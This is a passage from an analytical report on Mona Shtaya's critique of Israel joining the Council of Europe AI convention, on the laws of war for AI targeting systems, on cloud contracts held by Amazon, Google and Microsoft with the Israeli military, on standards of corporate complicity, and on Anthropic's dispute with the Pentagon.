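Supporters of the convention wanted as many countries as possible to sign. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had proposed a treaty open to states outside the organisation, and Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Secretary General at the time of the signing, said the treaty had "a potentially global reach", in remarks that Irish Tech News published. Their approach suggests an answer to Shtaya, though neither was defending Israel in particular. Excluding Israel would not have prevented any air strikes, while including it could eventually bind it in areas such as policing, welfare and border control. If Israel ratified the treaty, it would have to set up independent oversight and report to the other parties within two years.

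The treaty might even affect Project Nimbus. The Council of Europe explains that a state's duties under the treaty extend to private companies working under contract with public authorities. Those duties could cover AI services that Google and Amazon supply to civilian ministries, though not those they supply to the army for defence.

It is uncertain how much the convention would change. A state can meet many of its duties under the convention with existing laws, and the explanatory report says the convention creates no new human rights. In comments quoted by SecurityWeek, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called the convention's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them effectively.

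The timing also supports Shtaya's objection. Israel could present itself as a supporter of responsible AI from the day it signed, but the treaty's duties begin only after ratification, and more than two years later Israel had not ratified it. The United States, Britain and every other state on the list were in the same position, so this is a weakness of the treaty as a whole rather than a favour to Israel.

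Joining the treaty also gives a state power over later amendments and new members. Under the final clauses of the Council of Europe's text, an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. If Israel became a party, it could block an amendment extending the convention to military AI. States that did not take part in negotiating the text can be invited to join only with the unanimous consent of the parties, so Israel could also veto an invitation to Palestine. Shtaya raises neither point, but both support her view that letting Israel in has drawbacks.

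The convention does include one way to act on her call for accountability. Under Article 23(8), the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, can cease relations with a party from outside the organisation over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. The conference of the parties could then restrict that state's participation. Neither body could do this to Israel until the convention was in force and Israel had ratified it, and the decision would depend on governments that had been willing to negotiate alongside Israel during the war.

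### The laws of war and the UN talks

The laws of war do cover Lavender and the Gospel, because they apply whatever technology an army uses. Under the rule of distinction, a civil defence worker remains a civilian even if Lavender gives them a high rating. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders have to make that judgement for each attack, so a standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant is very hard to justify. The military replied that it examined each target individually, which implies that it accepts this standard.

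Under the duty to take precautions, a 20-second check might be defensible when troops are under fire, but it is much harder to defend when officers have chosen to wait until a man goes home.

A fourth rule requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. It comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Israel has not joined that protocol. The other three rules bind Israel as customary law. Lawyers disagree about whether the fourth does, and about whether it covers software that only recommends targets.

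States have been discussing more specific rules at the United Nations, under a weapons treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed negotiations on a set of rules. At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

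Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, while Israel, the United States and Russia opposed the proposed approach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. Israel's opposition is better evidence for Shtaya's charge than its signature on a convention that excludes defence, because it was resisting limits on weapons themselves.

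Even binding rules might not have covered the systems she wrote about. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without a person authorising each attack. With Lavender and the Gospel, an officer formally approves every strike, so new rules would cover them only if states also regulated such software or decided that a 20-second approval does not count as human authorisation.

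## What emerged about cloud and AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Shtaya said little about cloud companies while the evidence about them grew. In her traceable statements after 2023, she discusses social media and surveillance but not Project Nimbus or Microsoft's work for the Israeli army.

In Front Line Defenders' podcast *All about Digital Rights with Mona Shtaya*, recorded in October 2024, Shtaya describes Israel's Cyber Unit, a Justice Ministry office that asks platforms to remove posts without a legal order. She cites the unit's own figures, according to which platforms granted 87 to 90 percent of these requests in 2019 and 94 percent in the first weeks of the war. She says the companies omit such requests from their transparency reports, and she wants the requests disclosed.

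She also objects to official military accounts that explain why the army bombed a residential building, because she thinks platforms should not carry justifications of violence. Removing them would hurt her own side, since investigators can check the army's public explanations against what happened.

Shtaya says in the podcast that technology companies answer to people only where the law forces them to, an argument that applies equally to cloud companies. Her example is the European Union, where a 2022 law made platforms publish how many moderators they employ for each language. Campaigners in the Middle East had asked Meta for the same information for years and never got it.

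In April 2025 the Migration and Technology Monitor, a collective that studies border technology and had made Shtaya a fellow, published an interview with her. In a passage from the Turkish translation, she repeats her claim that Israel tests technology on Palestinians and then sells it to the world. She adds that Israel's use of technology for security and military purposes makes life hard, rather than technology itself.

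Colonel Avi Dadon, who ran purchasing for Israel's Defense Ministry until 2023, has said something similar about American companies. He said that serving the Israeli army was the strongest marketing a cloud company could have, and added, "For them, it's a laboratory." His remark supports only the commercial half of Shtaya's argument.

### Commercial clouds in the war

Dadon was speaking to +972 Magazine and Local Call for an August 2024 investigation, which Responsible Statecraft republished as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*. The investigation began with a recording of a talk Colonel Racheli Dembinsky gave near Tel Aviv on 10 July. Dembinsky commands Mamram, the unit that provides data processing for the whole army.

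She told an audience of about 100 that the army ran an "operational cloud" on its own servers, with programs for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, so many new users joined that they overloaded the system. The army switched on its spare servers and set up another data centre, but it still needed more capacity and went "outside, to the civilian world". Her slides showed the logos of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. She said the companies' most important advantage was their AI, and that working with them had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

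Dembinsky did not say which services the army had bought or what it did with them. The army told +972 that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the companies' public clouds.

Three anonymous intelligence officers said that Amazon supplied the Military Intelligence Directorate with a server farm for material from the mass surveillance of Gaza, including billions of audio files. One described working with two screens, one connected to the army's network and the other to Amazon's cloud. Other sources said that most of the army's purchases from Google and Amazon went through the Nimbus contract, and that the customers included units that handle classified information.

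This is much better evidence than Shtaya had in 2022, when she could only forecast that Nimbus would strengthen surveillance. A serving colonel described the use of commercial clouds to an audience, so the evidence for it no longer depends on anonymous witnesses. Anatoly Kushnir, whose company helped army units move to the cloud, also said on the record that some intelligence was on the civilian cloud, but that the most secret material and the "operational side" were not.

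Google's standard reply is that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, quotes this reply in an article written about a year into the war and contrasts it with a March 2024 contract that gave several military units access to Google's automation tools. The reply describes the intended use of Nimbus, which does not rule out other uses by a customer. It could also be accurate about Google but misleading about Nimbus as a whole, since the surveillance archive the officers described was on Amazon's servers.

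Amazon has said less. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Truthout's *US Tech Giants Are Storing Data for Israeli Military*, said neither company had disclosed what human rights due diligence it did before joining the project or which uses it would not allow.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but kept its own contracts with the military, and more is known about them because internal documents leaked. The Associated Press and the Guardian both reported on them in early 2025, and Marwa Fatafta collects the main figures in an October 2025 policy brief for Al-Shabaka. The army's average monthly use of Azure rose by 60 percent in the first six months of the war. According to the Associated Press, by March 2024 the army was using Microsoft and OpenAI tools nearly 200 times as much as in the week before the Hamas attack. The ministry also bought about 19,000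 hours of engineering and consulting for around $10 million.

The 200-fold increase is hard to interpret because it could reflect a small starting amount, and it doesn't distinguish translating a document from analysing an intercepted call. The engineering hours are more informative because they show that Microsoft's staff worked with the military, which goes beyond renting it machines.

Microsoft confirmed in May 2025 that it supplied the Defense Ministry with cloud and AI services. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it also said it had provided "limited emergency support" after the October attack to help rescue hostages, and had refused some requests. It denied building surveillance or combat applications for the army. A review it commissioned found no evidence to date that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. But Microsoft acknowledged that it could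 not see how customers used its software on their own servers, so the review could not have found evidence there.

Three months later the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had a separate, customised area within Azure, where it stored recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system had been running since 2022. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

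On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision in a blog post (AP, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* that the company told Israeli officials that storing the calls had broken its terms of service. Semafor called the move extraordinary, given Microsoft's decades of work with the Israeli military.

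Microsoft's decision is the strongest confirmation of the surveillance reporting, because the company had strong commercial reasons to reject that reporting. It said only that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's account. Fatafta writes that Microsoft admitted its technology was "complicit", but the company admitted only a breach of its terms. She is right that the suspension was limited, since many of Microsoft's other contracts with the military remained.

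The decision also complicates Shtaya's view that companies respond only to law. No regulator ordered Microsoft to act. The company had access to the relevant contracts throughout, and it acted after press reports and protests by its employees.

The practical effect of the restrictions is uncertain. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the archive out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes how the restrictions reportedly complicated the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October attack. He asked the court to block the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors were using against him.

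In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Adelson (2026) in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, a report for the Israeli site Ynet. Adelson calls the inquiry that led to these changes internal, while Fialkov (2026), in *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל*, calls it external. Both descriptions are probably fair, because Microsoft commissioned a law firm to carry out the inquiry.

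In May 2026 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update* (2026) reported that staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were trying to unionise because they refused to help turn AI into a weapon. On 7 December a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft and its executives a second warning about the company's contracts, announced in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The next day rights groups filed a complaint against Microsoft in the Netherlands, according to Middle East Monitor's *Dutch rights groups file complaint against Microsoft over role in monitoring Palestinians* (2026).

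### Whether the services supported targeting

Selling computing power to an army does not prove that the army used it to choose whom to bomb. The most direct testimony on that question concerns Amazon. Three sources who had taken part in attacks told +972 that the archive on Amazon's servers sometimes provided "supplementary information" before air strikes on suspected militants, and that some of those strikes killed many civilians. But defence sources also called the archive's operational value "negligible" compared with that of the army's own systems.

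In one case the information may have contributed to a decision not to strike. The army had located a senior Hamas commander in a large building full of displaced and sick people. An intelligence officer used the Amazon system, which can also help find targets, to learn who was inside. The army called off the attack because it did not know exactly where the commander was and feared further damage to Israel's image.

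Fatafta overstates this evidence when she writes that Amazon reportedly gave direct assistance in verifying targets. The sources described officers consulting data stored with Amazon but did not say that Amazon's staff took part. Tariq Kenney-Shawa, an Al-Shabaka analyst, also went beyond the evidence when he told +972 that the companies' role was "more than complicity" and amounted to direct participation.

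Nobody has shown that a cloud company helped build Lavender, and +972 said it could not confirm whether one had. Its article also reported that the army used Lavender less because it had come to consider the system insufficiently reliable, a reason Abraham's sources had not given in April.

A company's software can run on the army's internal servers, so the army's assurance that its attack systems stayed on those servers does not rule out their using such software. Microsoft sells AI tools for transcription, translation and image analysis that work without an internet connection. In 2022 one of its AI specialists showed graduates of Mamram how the company's facial recognition could pick out the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video. A former army technology official said the challenge was to bring the "brain" of the commercial services into the army's closed network. None of this proves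 that a targeting system uses such tools.

For Microsoft, the evidence comes from people in Unit 8200 who said officers used the stored calls to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. Sources also said the army used the calls in the West Bank to blackmail people, detain them or justify their killing after the fact. Microsoft has confirmed the surveillance but not these uses.

Google's clearest link to a specific person's mistreatment is through Google Photos, a consumer app outside Nimbus, so cancelling Nimbus would not have prevented it. Access Now cites a New York Times report that Israeli officers uploaded a database of known people to Google Photos and used its search function to identify faces in Gaza. In November 2023 soldiers at a checkpoint detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha after the system reportedly misidentified him. He said they blindfolded him and that he was beaten before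 his release.

### What complicity requires

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which all three companies endorse, set the broadest standard. They are not binding law. They distinguish between companies by how close they are to the harm:

| Relationship | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own conduct produces the harm | Stop and provide a remedy |
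| Contributing | It makes another party's abuse easier or more likely | Stop its part, press the other party to change and help provide a remedy |
| Being linked | A customer or partner does harm connected to its products, without its contribution | Use its influence and consider ending the relationship |

Google appears to be linked to harm through Google Photos rather than contributing to it, because anyone can use the app. Microsoft comes closer to contributing, since it provided Unit 8200 with a customised area and technical help. Under the principles, companies should carry out heightened human rights due diligence in conflict zones, and Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) noted that Microsoft had not disclosed whether it had done any.

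Criminal liability has stricter requirements. As Fatafta points out, the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try people but not corporations, so a case would have to be against individual executives. Prosecutors must show that an accomplice's help had a substantial effect on a particular crime, but not that the crime would have been impossible without it.

The state of mind required for assisting a crime is disputed. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people who knew that their acts would assist a crime, even if they did not want it to happen. A legal opinion commissioned by the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq and SOMO, a Dutch corporate research centre, takes this approach, and Access Now relies on it. But the ICC's statute refers to someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An executive who sold storage for profit, knowing that the customer might misuse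 it, could be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

A prosecution over air strikes would need evidence of an unlawful strike in which the company's service made a substantial difference, and no one has publicly identified one. A case about surveillance looks more promising. Human Rights Watch argues that mass surveillance has been instrumental in the crimes against humanity of apartheid and persecution, and the Azure archive was part of that surveillance. Prosecutors would still have to prove those crimes and what the executives knew.

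Executives' knowledge becomes easier to prove over time. Whatever Nadella knew in 2022, Microsoft's managers could not claim after August 2025 that they were unaware of the phone archive. Warnings from legal groups also help prove knowledge, because they create a record that executives had notice of the risk.

### The genocide findings

Shtaya, Fatafta and many other critics call the war a genocide. No international court has ruled that it is one. In January 2024, in a case brought by South Africa, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Palestinians in Gaza had plausible rights to protection from genocide and that those rights faced a real and imminent risk. Access Now describes this as a "plausible risk of genocide", which is imprecise. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained that the judges had not decided whether the accusation itself was plausible.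 As of late 2026, the court had not ruled on the accusation.

Amnesty International found in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, as did a UN commission of inquiry in September 2025. Human Rights Watch has accused Israel of extermination and "acts of genocide", a more cautious phrase that leaves the question of intent open. The ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, for war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not for genocide.

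Israel rejects all these accusations. It says that it is fighting Hamas in self-defence and tries to limit harm to civilians, and that Hamas endangers civilians by operating among them. It also disputes the ICC's jurisdiction.

Whether the companies are complicit in crimes depends less on the word "genocide" than the campaign slogans suggest. Someone can be an accomplice to a war crime or to persecution even if no court finds genocide. Complicity in genocide is harder to prove, because the accomplice must at least know of the perpetrator's genocidal intent.

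### What campaigners want the companies to do

Shtaya's proposals mostly aim to make companies more open and governments less willing to buy. She earlier called for an audit of Meta and for public pressure on governments, and has since called for disclosure of removal requests and for moderators who understand the region. She has not set out terms for a cloud contract with an army.

Human Rights Watch and five other organisations, including Access Now, wrote to Microsoft asking it to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities, suspend any service that contributes to abuses and end the relationship where necessary. This approach fits the evidence well because it distinguishes an archive of intercepted calls from, say, email for a civilian ministry. However, it depends on a company being able to find out what its customer does, and Microsoft has said it often cannot.

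Access Now's own demands are broader. It wants an arms embargo that also covers surveillance technology and products with both civilian and military uses. It asks companies to withdraw from business that may help maintain the occupation, and to consider leaving the market if they cannot influence Israel's conduct. Acting against one company at a time could let Unit 8200 move its data from Microsoft to a competitor, a weakness an embargo would address.

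The Al-Shabaka brief relies more on outside pressure. Fatafta recommends divestment, sanctions, lawsuits, binding rules on military AI, and alliances between lawyers and technology workers who can expose secret contracts. She leads Access Now's policy work on the Middle East, so her agreement with its position is not independent support for it. She concedes that prosecuting executives would be slow and difficult. The worker alliances come closest to what Shtaya proposed in 2022, and the Microsoft case supports them, since leaked documents and company insiders helped reveal the phone archive.

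All these proposals assume that a supplier can set limits on a military customer. The Nimbus terms reportedly prevent Google and Amazon from doing so, and in 2026 the United States government also resisted such limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

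The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that reasoning, having the control that campaigners want suppliers to use can count against a supplier. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.
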